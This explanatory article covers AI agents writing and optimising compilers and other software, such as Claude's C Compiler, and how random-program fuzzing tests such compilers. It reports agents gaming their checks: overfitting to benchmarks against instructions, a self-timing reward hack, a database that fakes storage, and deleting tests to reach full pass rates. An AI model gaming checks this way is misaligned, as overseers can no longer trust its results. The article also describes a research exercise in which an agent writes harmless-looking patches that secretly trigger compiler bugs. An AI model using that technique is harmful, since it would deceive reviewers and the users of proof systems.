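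A program can also give correct answers but be fast only on a particular benchmark. In Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse*, an agent spent a month improving FRE, an engine that searches text for patterns called regular expressions. Luu had told the agent not to overfit, meaning not to tune the program to the particular tests. FRE beat Rust's standard regex library on rebar, a broad benchmark suite, so Luu could have called it the world's fastest regex engine.

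But FRE was heavily overfitted to rebar. According to Luu's follow-up, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, this changed only when Luu warned the agent about a holdout, a set of tests kept out of the search. The agent then made its optimisations more general, and performance on the holdout became acceptable, though not better than an established engine's. Luu later had an agent add FRE's compiled search to ripgrep, a popular search tool. A few very simple searches ran two to four times as fast, but the gain on representative holdout searches was about 7%.

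People did this long before language models. Luu recalls that Sun found a way to make one program in a standard benchmark run 12 times faster. This used to take skilled engineers a lot of time, but agents now make it easy. Qu and colleagues cite a stricter retest of an older GPU benchmark, in which the best model's speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its code was slower than the baseline.

### What holdouts and outside checks repair

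A holdout shows whether a speed gain extends to inputs that the search didn't use, but only if the holdout results don't influence the search. Developers who keep whichever version scores best on the holdout are optimising for it too. In CompoundingKernel, the agents never saw official scores, but people used the leaderboard to decide which problems got more agents, so the leaderboard was only partly independent of the search.

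More data of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the database that stored nothing, because the agent could have recomputed those values too. Liu and colleagues recommend using values with hidden randomness that changes each run, so that no program can reconstruct them. They also suggest restarting the database to check that the data is still there. For the array trick, they recommend shuffling the keys unpredictably. Jitskit also has an auditing agent that regularly reads the code for such tricks and adds tests against them. With these defences, its databases beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times.

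Such checks catch only the tricks that someone has thought of. For roughly the first third of CompoundingKernel's run on one problem, the kernels on the best path timed several versions of themselves when they first ran and picked the fastest. Qu and colleagues later banned this as a reward hack, and removing it reduced the speed by 6%. For a while, a bug in their scoring program also counted incomplete test runs as correct.

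A proof of correctness rules out even tricks that nobody anticipated, as long as the specification is right. For example, a database that stores only seeds cannot return every possible record, because a 16-byte seed can take 2<sup>128</sup> values and a 100-byte record can take 2<sup>800</sup>. Ye and colleagues also asked agents for rewrites of 189 small Lean functions with proofs of correctness, and got faster versions of 156. The median speedup was only 1.12×, but one function ran thousands of times faster after an agent replaced an exponential-time search with a method that reuses earlier results.

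A proved program can still be overfitted to a benchmark. Ye and colleagues show how to specialise a program without making it wrong elsewhere. Suppose f is the original function and g is a faster one that is correct only when the input has some property P. The program can then use

```
h(x) = g(x)    if P(x)
h(x) = f(x)    otherwise
```

An agent that proves g(x) = f(x) whenever P(x) holds has also proved that h always equals f. Jitskit's array trick would be legitimate in this form, using the array for keys that fit it and an ordinary index for all others. Checking P adds time to each call.

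## Whole compilers written by coding agents

A coding agent can also write the compiler itself. The best-known attempt is Claude's C Compiler, or CCC. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, started it to see how much a group of agents could build with almost no supervision. According to his *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for two weeks. In nearly 2,000 sessions, they read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux kernel.

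Carlini asked for an optimising compiler that was compatible with GCC, supported several kinds of processor and needed no outside code. Carlini also required an intermediate representation in static single assignment (SSA) form, where each variable gets its value in only one place, because this makes many optimisations easier. The agents worked out most of the rest without internet access.

### How the agents worked together

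An agent's session ends when the agent has finished part of the job or is waiting for an answer from a person. Carlini therefore ran each agent in an endless loop, though one agent accidentally shut its own loop down. Whenever a session ended, a short script started another in a fresh container (an isolated Linux environment) with the same instructions to split the problem into small pieces, track progress and carry on until the compiler was perfect. Each new session had no memory of the last, so the agents also had to keep progress notes in the repository.

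No agent was in charge of the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder in the shared Git repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. A few agents had permanent jobs, such as removing duplicate code or making the compiled programs faster.

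Most of Carlini's work went into the tests, since the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, even if it was the wrong one. Carlini collected existing test suites for C compilers, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests for mistakes that the agents kept making. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added regression tests that ran automatically on each change to prevent this.

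Left alone, the agents also spent hours running tests instead of making progress. A quick mode therefore ran only a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell whether its latest change had broken something. Samples differed between agents, so 16 agents with 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests.

### Using GCC to find the faulty file

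A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. Compiling the Linux kernel was more like a single test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. Code from GCC and CCC can be part of the same kernel, because both compilers follow the same conventions for such things as passing arguments to functions. The search went like this:

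1. Choose some of the kernel's files at random. Compile those with CCC and all the others with GCC.
2. Try the kernel. If it works, CCC has probably compiled the chosen files correctly, so choose a different set.
3. If it fails, recompile some of the chosen files with GCC and try again. If the kernel now works, the fault involves a file that just went back to GCC. If it still fails, there is a fault among the files still compiled by CCC.
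4. Repeat until one file is left, then fix the bug in CCC that affects it.

A standard x86 configuration of Linux 6.9 has 2,844 C files. If each round halves the number of suspect files, 12 rounds are enough to find one bad file. The agents started from different random sets of files, so they found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

Some files failed only in pairs. The kernel worked if CCC compiled either file alone, but not if it compiled both. This could happen if, for example, CCC's code used more stack space than GCC's and the stack overflowed only when a chain of calls passed through both files. There are about four million pairs of files, too many to try. Carlini used delta debugging, which starts from a set of files that fails and keeps giving groups of them back to GCC as long as the kernel still fails, until only the files that together cause the failure are left.

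This method finds only bugs that make the kernel fail during testing. It also needs an existing compiler for the same language, so it wouldn't help agents write the first compiler for a new language.

### What CCC could compile

CCC could build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled large programs such as PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. According to the project's README, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the compiled PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests, and CCC builds over 150 other projects.

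On x86, CCC used GCC to compile part of Linux. An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 KB for the code that runs in it. CCC compiled that code to more than 60 KB, so it called GCC instead.

When Carlini announced the project, CCC still had an unreliable assembler, which turns assembly into machine code, and an unreliable linker, which joins the compiled files into one program. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Three days later, an independent test, *CCC vs GCC* (2026), found that CCC compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but linking then failed with 40,784 undefined references. CCC had written incorrect instructions for filling in addresses in two of the kernel's tables. The test didn't use GCC's assembler for the C files, so CCC's own assembler may have been at fault. According to the README, PostgreSQL, SQLite and more than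 a dozen other projects now pass their tests with CCC's own assembler and linker.

Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining problems, but fixes and new features kept breaking other parts of the compiler. The README's only human-written paragraph includes the warning "I do not recommend you use this code!"

### How fast its code runs

Carlini reports that CCC's code is less efficient with every optimisation on than GCC's with all of them off. That isn't true of every program. Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, timed a simulator of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, and CCC's version was 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised one. The table shows how long CCC's programs took relative to GCC's:

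| Program | GCC without optimisation | GCC with `-O2` | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine simulator | about 0.9 | 2.8 | Gnanasekaran |
| Small test with 32 variables | 4.2 | 42 | *CCC vs GCC* |
| SQLite benchmark | 737 | 1,242 | *CCC vs GCC* |

Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, tested Claude's C Compiler (CCC) on the eight programs in the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark suite that are written entirely in C. On average, the programs lost over 70% of their performance when compiled with CCC instead of GCC, so they took more than three times as long to run. The CCC build of one program, itself a version of GCC, kept crashing on an Arm processor.

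The main reason for the slow code is that CCC makes poor use of registers. It keeps most variables in memory and moves them around through a single register, as in this fragment:

```
mov  rax, [rbp-0x1580]    load a value from the stack
mov  [rbp-0x2ae8], rax    store it elsewhere on the stack
```

Chips and Cheese found that CCC compiled `current = A[current]`, which reads one array element, into a chain of nine instructions, while GCC used one.

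Registers can't explain the SQLite result, though. CCC's version took over two hours, about 98% of it on a single query. That query selects the rows of a 100,000-row table whose value doesn't appear in a second table of about 10,000 rows. *CCC vs GCC* argues that a small delay in each step grew over a billion steps. But if every step took 12 times as long, the whole query would take 12 times as long, and the test measured a slowdown of 158,000 times. GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too quickly for a billion steps. It probably looked each value up in an index, while CCC's version searched the whole second table every time. CCC may have miscompiled the part of SQLite that builds or uses the index. The answers were still correct, so a test that checks only answers would not reveal such a bug.

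CCC took 87 seconds and 1.6 GB of memory to compile SQLite. GCC took 65 seconds and 272 MB without optimisation, or over seven minutes with `-O2`. CCC runs the same 15 passes whatever optimisation level the user asks for. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) also found that one of CCC's optimisations didn't seem to do anything. It was meant to make a program compute a repeated expression only once, but the compiled programs still computed it each time. Ordinary tests miss this kind of failure too, since the program's output is the same either way.

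### Lattner's review

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, studied CCC's source code and history. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) calls the project a milestone because the agents kept a large system coherent, whereas earlier tools mostly wrote small pieces of code. The first major commit set out the basic architecture, and many subsystems have excellent design documents.

CCC's design is conventional. One of its passes has the same name, Mem2Reg, as the LLVM pass that removes unnecessary memory slots, such as those Clang first gave the variables in `share`. Lattner sees nothing new in CCC and compares it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

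Lattner's main criticism is that the agents often wrote code to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, so CCC won't work well on programs unlike those in its tests. Within hours of the release, someone reported that the README's own "hello world" program didn't compile on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, because CCC couldn't find two standard header files. Fuzzing later found more bugs.

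CCC also accepts many programs that a C compiler must reject. A programmer who has written several industrial compilers fed it obscure examples from a book on the C standard and described the results in the Shape of Code post. CCC handled many of them, but it accepted arithmetic on whole structures and two variables with the same name in the same scope. The post suggests that the model learned from code that compiles, which contains no such errors.

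A limitation listed in the README could do more harm. C programmers mark a variable `_Atomic` if several threads may change it at once, but CCC ignores the mark. Suppose an atomic counter holds 5 and two threads each add 1. In the code CCC generates, both threads can read 5 and write 6, so one addition is lost. This miscompilation would show up only when the two updates overlap.

### Was it all in the training data?

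Many critics said the agents had only reproduced what the model had seen in training. One, quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, accused Anthropic of spending $20,000 on code it had already scraped. GCC and LLVM are open source, and Lattner thinks Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He also mentions reports that some of CCC's header files and utility code closely resemble existing ones.

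Carlini calls CCC a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. That term usually means that the programmers have never seen the original code, but the model had seen it in training. The Shape of Code found no matches elsewhere for a selection of CCC's comments, but this is weak evidence against copying, since a model can reword comments when it translates code.

The best reply is that earlier models failed when Carlini gave them the same task, although they had presumably learned from much the same compilers. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. So having seen GCC's source code isn't enough to write a compiler that can build Linux. The slow code that CCC generates also suggests that the model wasn't simply reproducing GCC, which has a far better method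 of assigning registers.

The objection does limit what the experiment shows about new problems. C has decades of published compilers and test suites, so success with C is weaker evidence that agents could write a compiler for a language that has neither. Lattner defends learning from older compilers but notes that agents do best when they can measure success, which is hard for a completely new idea.

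Agents have written compilers for less common languages too. In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, Biggar describes one for Darklang. Claude Code wrote all of it over two weeks, including 38,261 lines of F#, and its programs were 3.81 times slower than Rust's on the full set of benchmarks. Python was 114 times slower than Rust. In *Jasper rough cut*, Lavena (2026) reports spending $1,398 and about two hours a day in September on agents that are building a compiler for Jasper, a new language. These projects had less opportunity than CCC to copy a finished compiler for the same language, but they still rely on well-known techniques.

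Whether the code is original hardly matters for correctness, because a copied bug does as much harm as a new one, but it can matter legally. GCC's licence sets conditions for anyone who distributes modified copies, and Lattner says it is unclear where learning ends and copying begins.

### Compilers written since February

Opus 4.6 is now an old model, so CCC is a poor guide to what agents can do today. In August 2026, Huang, Liang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to build another C compiler, jcc, from an empty repository (*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, 2026). They paid $44.38 in model fees, about 1/450 of what CCC cost. The agents wrote 219,676 lines of Rust in 123 hours. Unlike Carlini's agents, they had managers, which divided the work by folder and reviewed each change before accepting it.

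jcc passed all 220 tests in one standard suite and 32 of 36 programs from LLVM's tests, and it compiled SQLite. On 100 randomly generated programs, it matched Clang's results on 93, and the other seven ran out of time under both compilers. Huang and colleagues don't report an attempt to compile Linux, so jcc may be less capable than CCC despite being twice as long.

If agents can edit the list of tests, a higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean a better compiler. In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues gave a compiler written by another model, GLM 5.2, to two new teams of agents and told them to reach a 100% pass rate. The team using DeepSeek passed all 1,820 of its remaining LLVM tests, but it had removed 50 of the original 1,870, some because they were meant for other processors and some because they used features that the compiler didn't support. The team using GLM 5.2 kept a different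 selection and passed 1,445 out of 1,448. Some repairs to the tests were justified, as the original test program had wrongly failed 190 correct results.

Huang and colleagues don't report how fast programs compiled with jcc run. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between GCC and a C compiler that one of the strongest models of late 2026 wrote from scratch. The closest figures come from *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One person directed agents that translated the core of CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of that person's 1,071 messages to the agents suggested how to solve a technical problem.

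With `-O2`, programs compiled by the new version ran about as fast as those compiled by CompCert. On average, 29 small programs took 1.26 times as long to run as when compiled by GCC. For six larger programs, the ratio ranged from 1.01 for SQLite to 2.16 for a simulation of particle transport, although Wang and colleagues timed each of these only once. The new version took about twice as long as CompCert to compile a program.

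These speeds mostly reflect optimisations that people designed for CompCert. Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the Lean version without breaking its correctness proof. It added three kinds of optimisation with no further human input. One, path splitting, helps with code like this:

```c
if (c) k = 1; else k = n;
return x * k;
```

After the `if`, `k` could have more than one value, so the compiler has to keep the multiplication. Path splitting makes a separate copy of the second line for each branch. In the first copy `k` is always 1, so a later pass can replace `x * k` with `x`. The agent used the same copying method to unroll loops, which lets later passes optimise several rounds of a loop together. The third optimisation reorders instructions so that the program needs fewer registers at once.

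Together with changes to existing passes, these additions made the small programs run in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert. If the earlier GCC timings still apply, that is about 11% slower than with GCC. GPT-6 Astra started from a mature compiler, though, so this doesn't show how fast programs would run if compiled by a compiler it wrote alone.

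## Testing a compiler with random programs

Claude's C Compiler (CCC) passed nearly all the tests in most standard suites, but the agents that wrote it had spent two weeks working to pass tests of that kind. Programs that nobody has compiled before are a better check. Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah, randomly generate as many such programs as a tester has time to run.

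### Random programs with one right answer

A large C program made of random pieces will almost certainly do something undefined, such as overflow a signed integer. Its output may then differ between correct compilers, so a difference wouldn't reveal a bug. The generator therefore has to produce valid programs with only one correct output.

Csmith, which Yang and colleagues developed, builds each program step by step from a grammar for part of C. It picks a construct at random, such as a loop or an assignment, checks that the new piece is safe, and throws it away if not. For example, it tracks what each pointer may point to, so that the program never reads a variable that no longer exists. It doesn't track the numbers that the program will compute. Instead, it puts risky arithmetic inside small wrapper functions that check the values when the program runs. This one, for unsigned division,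 follows an example from Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, in *CSMITHEDGE*:

```c
unsigned checked_divide(unsigned top, unsigned bottom) {
    if (bottom == 0)
        return top;
    return top / bottom;
}
```

The program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. Csmith can't predict this number, so testers use differential testing, which means compiling the program with several compilers, or with and without optimisation, and comparing the checksums. If one of three compilers produces a different checksum from the other two, it is probably the faulty one.

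Differential testing would miss a bug that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. That is less reassuring for a compiler written by a language model, because the model was probably trained on the source code of GCC and Clang and might have reproduced a mistake from them.

YARPGen can compute a program's correct output while generating the program. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) explains that it tracks the value of every variable, which is feasible because its standard programs contain no loops. If an operation would be undefined for those values, YARPGen replaces it with a similar one that is safe. Suppose `a` is 2,000,000,000 and `b` is 1,500,000,000. Their sum doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit integer, so YARPGen changes `a + b` to `a - b`, which is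 500,000,000.

A compiler that could see these values might replace the whole computation with its result, leaving little to test, so YARPGen sets the variables in a separate file. YARPGen could predict every answer, but Livinskii and colleagues still compared compilers' outputs in their own study, because a predicted answer may become wrong when someone shortens the program.

### Shrinking a failing program

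Large programs expose more bugs. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, programs of about 81 KB exposed the most, but that is far too long for a compiler developer to search by hand. Before reporting a bug, the tester has to cut the program down to the few lines that trigger it.

The basic method is delta debugging, which Carlini also used to find the kernel files that CCC miscompiled. It removes part of the program, tests what remains, and keeps the shorter version if the compilers still disagree. The danger is that a shorter program may be undefined. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, give this example:

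```c
int main(void) {
    int x;
    x = 2;
    return x + 1;
}
```

Suppose a faulty compiler makes this program return something other than 3. If the reducer deletes `x = 2`, the program reads a variable that has no value, and GCC and Clang can return different results without either being wrong. Because the compilers still disagree, the reducer keeps the useless program and continues from there. Compiler developers receive many reports about such programs. The makers of the Keil C compiler said that fewer than 1% of the bug reports they received described actual bugs.

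Regehr and colleagues therefore check the shortened versions for undefined behaviour. Their best tool, C-Reduce, also makes changes that plain deletion can't, such as removing a function's argument together with the matching value in every call. Some changes lengthen the program but allow bigger cuts later. Programs of 37 to 297 KB usually shrank to less than half a kilobyte.

### What Csmith found in 2011

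Yang and colleagues spent three years testing 11 C compilers, including five commercial ones, and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC's developers classified 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a release. Each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries.

The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the test that decides whether an optimisation applies. For example, a compiler can simplify

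```
(x == c1) || (x < c2)     to     x < c2
```

if c1 is less than c2, because the second condition then covers the first. LLVM applied this rule to `(x == 0) || (x < -3)`. Zero isn't less than −3, but the safety check compared the two as unsigned numbers, and as an unsigned 32-bit number −3 is 4,294,967,293. LLVM therefore reduced the expression to `x < -3`, which gives the wrong answer when `x` is 0.

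A test suite can run every line of that check without revealing the mistake, which appears only with certain constants. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of GCC's code that the tests ran from 75.1% to only 75.6%. The random programs probably found bugs mainly because they put unusual combinations of values through code that the existing tests ran.

The verified compiler CompCert did much better, although Csmith found bugs in it too. Version 1.6 for PowerPC processors compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to 0, but `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, so the answer should be 1. This bug and five similar ones were in front-end code that the proof didn't cover. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to some of that code.

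Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the processor, which set no limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore put −44,432 into a 16-bit field whose minimum is −32,768. The assembler rejected the instruction, so users would at least have noticed the error.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six CPU-years. By early 2011 they could no longer find any miscompilation in its development version. They never found one in its optimisation passes, though they found some in those of every other compiler they tested.

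### When a generator stops finding bugs

By 2019, LLVM's developers had fixed most of the bugs Csmith could find. Even-Mendoza and colleagues recount that Regehr ran a million tests overnight that July without a crash or miscompilation. This is called saturation, when a generator still produces new programs but they no longer reveal new bugs.

A compiler may still have bugs after saturation. Every generator produces some code patterns more often than others, and the remaining bugs are those that its programs rarely or never trigger. Csmith's wrappers, for example, put each arithmetic operation behind its own safety check, which might keep an optimiser from ever applying a faulty rule for simplifying `x * 6 / 3`.

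Even-Mendoza and colleagues changed Csmith to remove wrappers that a program didn't need and to relax some of its other rules. Some of the resulting programs had undefined behaviour, so they used separate tools to filter those out. The new version, CsmithEdge, found seven miscompilation bugs in recent versions of GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that the ordinary Csmith missed even in intensive testing.

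A new generator can find many more bugs. YARPGen leaves its arithmetic unwrapped and varies the kinds of code it favours from one program to the next. For example, it may fill one part of a program with bitwise operations or keep reusing the same few constants, because many optimisations apply only to such patterns. It found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler. Its developers later rewrote it to generate loops, and *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr) reports another 122 bugs in various compilers.

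Other methods start from existing programs. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes one that runs a program on a chosen input and notes which statements never execute. Deleting some of those statements shouldn't change the output for that input, so if it does, the compiler has a bug. This idea led to reports of more than 1,600 bugs in GCC and LLVM.

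Saturation can also end when developers change the compiler. RISE, an industry project for software on RISC-V processors, continuously runs Csmith and YARPGen against GCC and finds bugs that GCC's own test suite misses.

### Eleven fixes to Claude's C Compiler

Nobody had used these generators on CCC while its agents were building it, as far as the published accounts show, so there was plenty left to find. In a first test, reported on GitHub, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) then set up a loop with YARPGen, shrank each failing program with a newer version of C-Reduce, and asked OpenAI's Codex agent to fix the bug and add a regression test. One of the shrunken programs came down to this calculation:

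```c
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b = a / (long)3;
```

The `(long)` makes the 3 a signed 64-bit integer, so C also converts `a` to that type before dividing. The number fits easily, and the division drops the remainder of 2:

```
3357492005 = 3 × 1119164001 + 2
```

The result also fits in `b`, and the rest of the program prints it unchanged, so the output should be 1119164001.

Regehr doesn't give CCC's answer, but one of Codex's fixes suggests what went wrong. Division is slow, so compilers often replace division by a constant with multiplication. To divide a signed 32-bit number by 3, a compiler can multiply it by 1,431,655,766 and drop the last 32 bits of the product (with a small correction for negative numbers). The multiplier is slightly more than a third of 2<sup>32</sup>, so the result is slightly too high before rounding down. For positive numbers up to 2,147,483,647, the largest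 signed 32-bit integer, rounding down removes the excess. CCC wrongly treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they were also within this limit. For 3,357,492,005, the product divided by 2<sup>32</sup> is about 1,119,164,002.19, so this shortcut would give 1,119,164,002, which is one too high.

After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no further miscompilations. Regehr then tested about 200,000 Csmith programs and found none either, although no Csmith program had prompted any of the fixes.

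Codex worked only from the shrunken programs and comparisons with GCC and LLVM. It went badly wrong only once, when shrinking had introduced undefined behaviour into a program, and Regehr discarded that attempt. He had half expected the fixes to turn the compiler into a mess. CCC needed only 11 fixes, though it could have been so specialised for its original tests that no small set of changes would help. This is good evidence against the worst version of Lattner's criticism, that the agents wrote code for the tests instead of the general problem.

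Regehr was less impressed by the bugs themselves. Most were mistakes that a programmer might make after reading the C standard carelessly, and a serious compiler wouldn't have them. Regehr doesn't recall finding one like that in GCC, and remembers perhaps one or two in Clang, which was very new when the group began testing it. The bugs that random tests find in mature compilers are mostly in complicated optimisations.

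Codex's descriptions broadly support this view. Ten of the 11 bugs involve confusion over the width of an integer or whether it is signed. But about seven were in optimisation passes, so they weren't all simple misreadings of C. A similar bug made Ubuntu's version of GCC treat 1 as greater than 255, although Ubuntu had modified that version heavily and the original GCC didn't have the bug.

### How much 200,000 passes prove

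If a compiler fails on a fraction p of the programs that a generator produces, the chance that n independent programs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^200,000 = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / 200,000 = 0.000015
```

If CCC failed on more than about 1.5 programs in 100,000, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. Before the fixes, it had failed on about 14 in 100 Csmith programs. The test programs were new, so Codex couldn't have written special cases for them.

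Rare bugs are still possible within the limit. Livinskii and colleagues found that bugs vary widely in frequency. One bug might affect 1% of test programs, another 0.01% and a third 0.0001%. A run of 200,000 programs has an 18% chance of triggering the third bug at least once. Developers usually have to fix the common bugs first, because otherwise the rare ones are lost among thousands of failures with the same few causes.

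The calculation also applies only to programs like those in the test. The standard version of YARPGen generates no loops and no calls between its test functions. Csmith in 2011 generated both, but no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Neither tool would detect that CCC ignores the `_Atomic` mark, since that bug needs two threads to appear. They also don't test whether CCC rejects invalid programs, which it often fails to do. A banking application or an operating system could have a much higher failure rate than 1.5 in 100,000 without these tests showing it.

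### Bugs in compilers that people wrote

A miscompilation rate means little without something to compare it with. These are results for CCC and several versions of LLVM on Csmith programs:

| Compiler | Programs miscompiled | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM 2.4 | about 7.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| LLVM 2.8 | about 2 in a million | Yang and colleagues |
| LLVM in July 2019 | none in a million | Even-Mendoza and colleagues |
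| CCC before the fixes | 14 of 101 | Regehr |
| CCC after 11 fixes | none in about 200,000 | Regehr |

The tests used different versions and settings of Csmith, so only large differences in the results are meaningful. A single common bug can also cause a high failure rate. An early release of LLVM miscompiled random programs about half as often as CCC did at first, and LLVM improved greatly over the next four releases, while its developers were fixing bugs that Csmith had found. The repaired CCC can't be distinguished from LLVM 2.8 on this evidence, because a compiler that fails on two programs in a million has a 67% chance of passing 200,000 without a failure. But LLVM 2.8 optimised code far better, and most bugs in mature compilers occur in optimisations.

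Even today's leading compilers have many bugs that nobody has found. In January 2026, Justin Lebar, who has worked on machine-learning compilers at Google and OpenAI, spent a few weeks building a fuzzer for LLVM with the AI agent Codex and found five bugs in LLVM's `instcombine` pass. In May, Lebar tested ptxas, the NVIDIA program that turns PTX into machine code. This time AI agents wrote the whole fuzzer, shrank the failing programs, and changed the fuzzer after each find so that it wouldn't keep finding the same bug. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) reports 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, found within three days, and about 80 a week later. Some of these probably share a cause, but many reduce to fairly ordinary instruction sequences.

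The same method worked about as well on the part of LLVM that generates code for AMD's graphics chips. When both fuzzers slowed down, Lebar had Claude start 50 agents at a time to read LLVM's source code. The agents reported a bug every four minutes in the AMD code and almost two a minute in the code for x86 processors, and they were still finding more when Lebar stopped them.

| Method | Approximate cost | Result |
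|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, with Claude at normal prices | $1,000 for a few days | programs that demonstrably go wrong |
| Agents reading source code | over $10,000 in a few hours | hundreds of plausible bugs, some of them false alarms |

Lebar had examined only about 30 of the agents' reports and gave no false-alarm rate, and the agents' bugs were less serious on average than the fuzzer's. The "hundreds" of bugs are therefore not hundreds of confirmed miscompilations. In an update on 1 June, Lebar estimated, with a very large margin of error, that a newer Claude model had cut the cost of finding each fairly serious bug to perhaps a fifth.

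One alarming bug among the 30 was that LLVM sometimes split an atomic store, which other threads must see either completely or not at all, into two ordinary stores. Suppose a program changes a 64-bit number from 4,294,967,295 to 4,294,967,296, and each store writes half of it. Another thread that reads the number between the two stores gets either 0 or 8,589,934,591. Lebar thinks this bug would have been very hard to find with a fuzzer, because it rarely shows and multithreaded programs are hard to test at random.

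A machine-made compiler should therefore be judged against compilers written by people, which are far from perfect. Bug counts are a poor way to compare them, because LLVM has had much more scrutiny than CCC and does much more. An overnight run that finds no bugs is also weaker evidence of correctness for CCC than for LLVM, which has been tested for years with other generators and is very widely used.

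### Do these bugs affect real programs?

Random programs look nothing like the code people write, so some developers doubt that the bugs they reveal matter. Marcozzi and colleagues tested this with 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Fuzzers had found 27, users 10, and a verification tool 8. The researchers compiled 309 software packages from Debian, a version of Linux, with LLVM before and after each fix, and ran a package's tests on both compiled versions if they differed.

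| | Found by fuzzers | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs studied | 27 | 10 |
| Bugs that changed at least one package | 12 | 2 |
| Test failures caused in the 309 packages | 1 | 1 |

So the fuzzers' bugs mattered at least as much as the ones users had run into, but neither kind mattered much. Even the 12 fuzzer-found bugs that changed packages usually changed only a tiny fraction of the packages' functions. The packages' tests could have missed some failures, since in a sample of 39 packages they ran only about half the code. Marcozzi and colleagues therefore inspected some of the changed functions by hand. Many of the changes were harmless, and the rest could cause a failure only in very unusual circumstances.

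A few such bugs do reach users. Livinskii and colleagues report that about 10% of the LLVM bugs they found with YARPGen turned up independently in projects such as SQLite, Chromium and LibreOffice, sometimes more than a year after the team had reported them.

Marcozzi and colleagues studied LLVM, a mature compiler, and their result shouldn't be applied to a new one. People compile huge amounts of code with LLVM every day, so a bug that breaks ordinary programs soon gets noticed and fixed. The bugs left for fuzzers to find are mostly obscure. CCC has no such history, and its early bugs involved ordinary arithmetic that mixes signed and unsigned numbers.

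Even an obscure bug can be dangerous if someone wants to trigger it. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, studied 88 known miscompilation bugs in LLVM and the Rust compiler. They were interested in zero-knowledge virtual machines, which produce a proof that a program ran correctly, so others don't have to rerun it. The proof covers the compiled program, so if the compiler made a mistake, the system can produce a valid proof of the wrong result.

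Accidental failures were again rare. Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with faulty and repaired compilers, and 447 of 552 comparisons gave identical files. They found no difference in behaviour in the other 105. They then asked an AI agent to patch 20 projects so that each patch looked like a harmless improvement but triggered a known compiler bug. It succeeded in 11, at a typical cost of about $40 per project. Four of its 12 successful patches made the program produce a wrong output, and the other eight made it fail on a valid input.

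One patch was for a photo editor that proves which edits it made. The agent added a faster way to brighten or darken an image, with a check that sends a few special values to the old code. One is −128, the smallest signed 8-bit number. Its negative, 128, doesn't fit in eight bits and wraps around to −128, so the check looks for numbers that equal their own negative. But LLVM had wrongly kept an `nsw` ("no signed wrap") flag, which lets the compiler assume that such wraparound never happens, and the check missed −128. The editor then left the image unchanged but presented it as darkened, and the system would have produced a valid proof that it had been darkened.

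A reviewer couldn't catch this by reading the patch, and a proof about the source code wouldn't help, because the source is correct. Tan and colleagues advise projects to track the known bugs in their compiler version, but that doesn't protect them from an attacker who finds a new bug with a fuzzer and keeps it secret.

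## Checking each compilation separately

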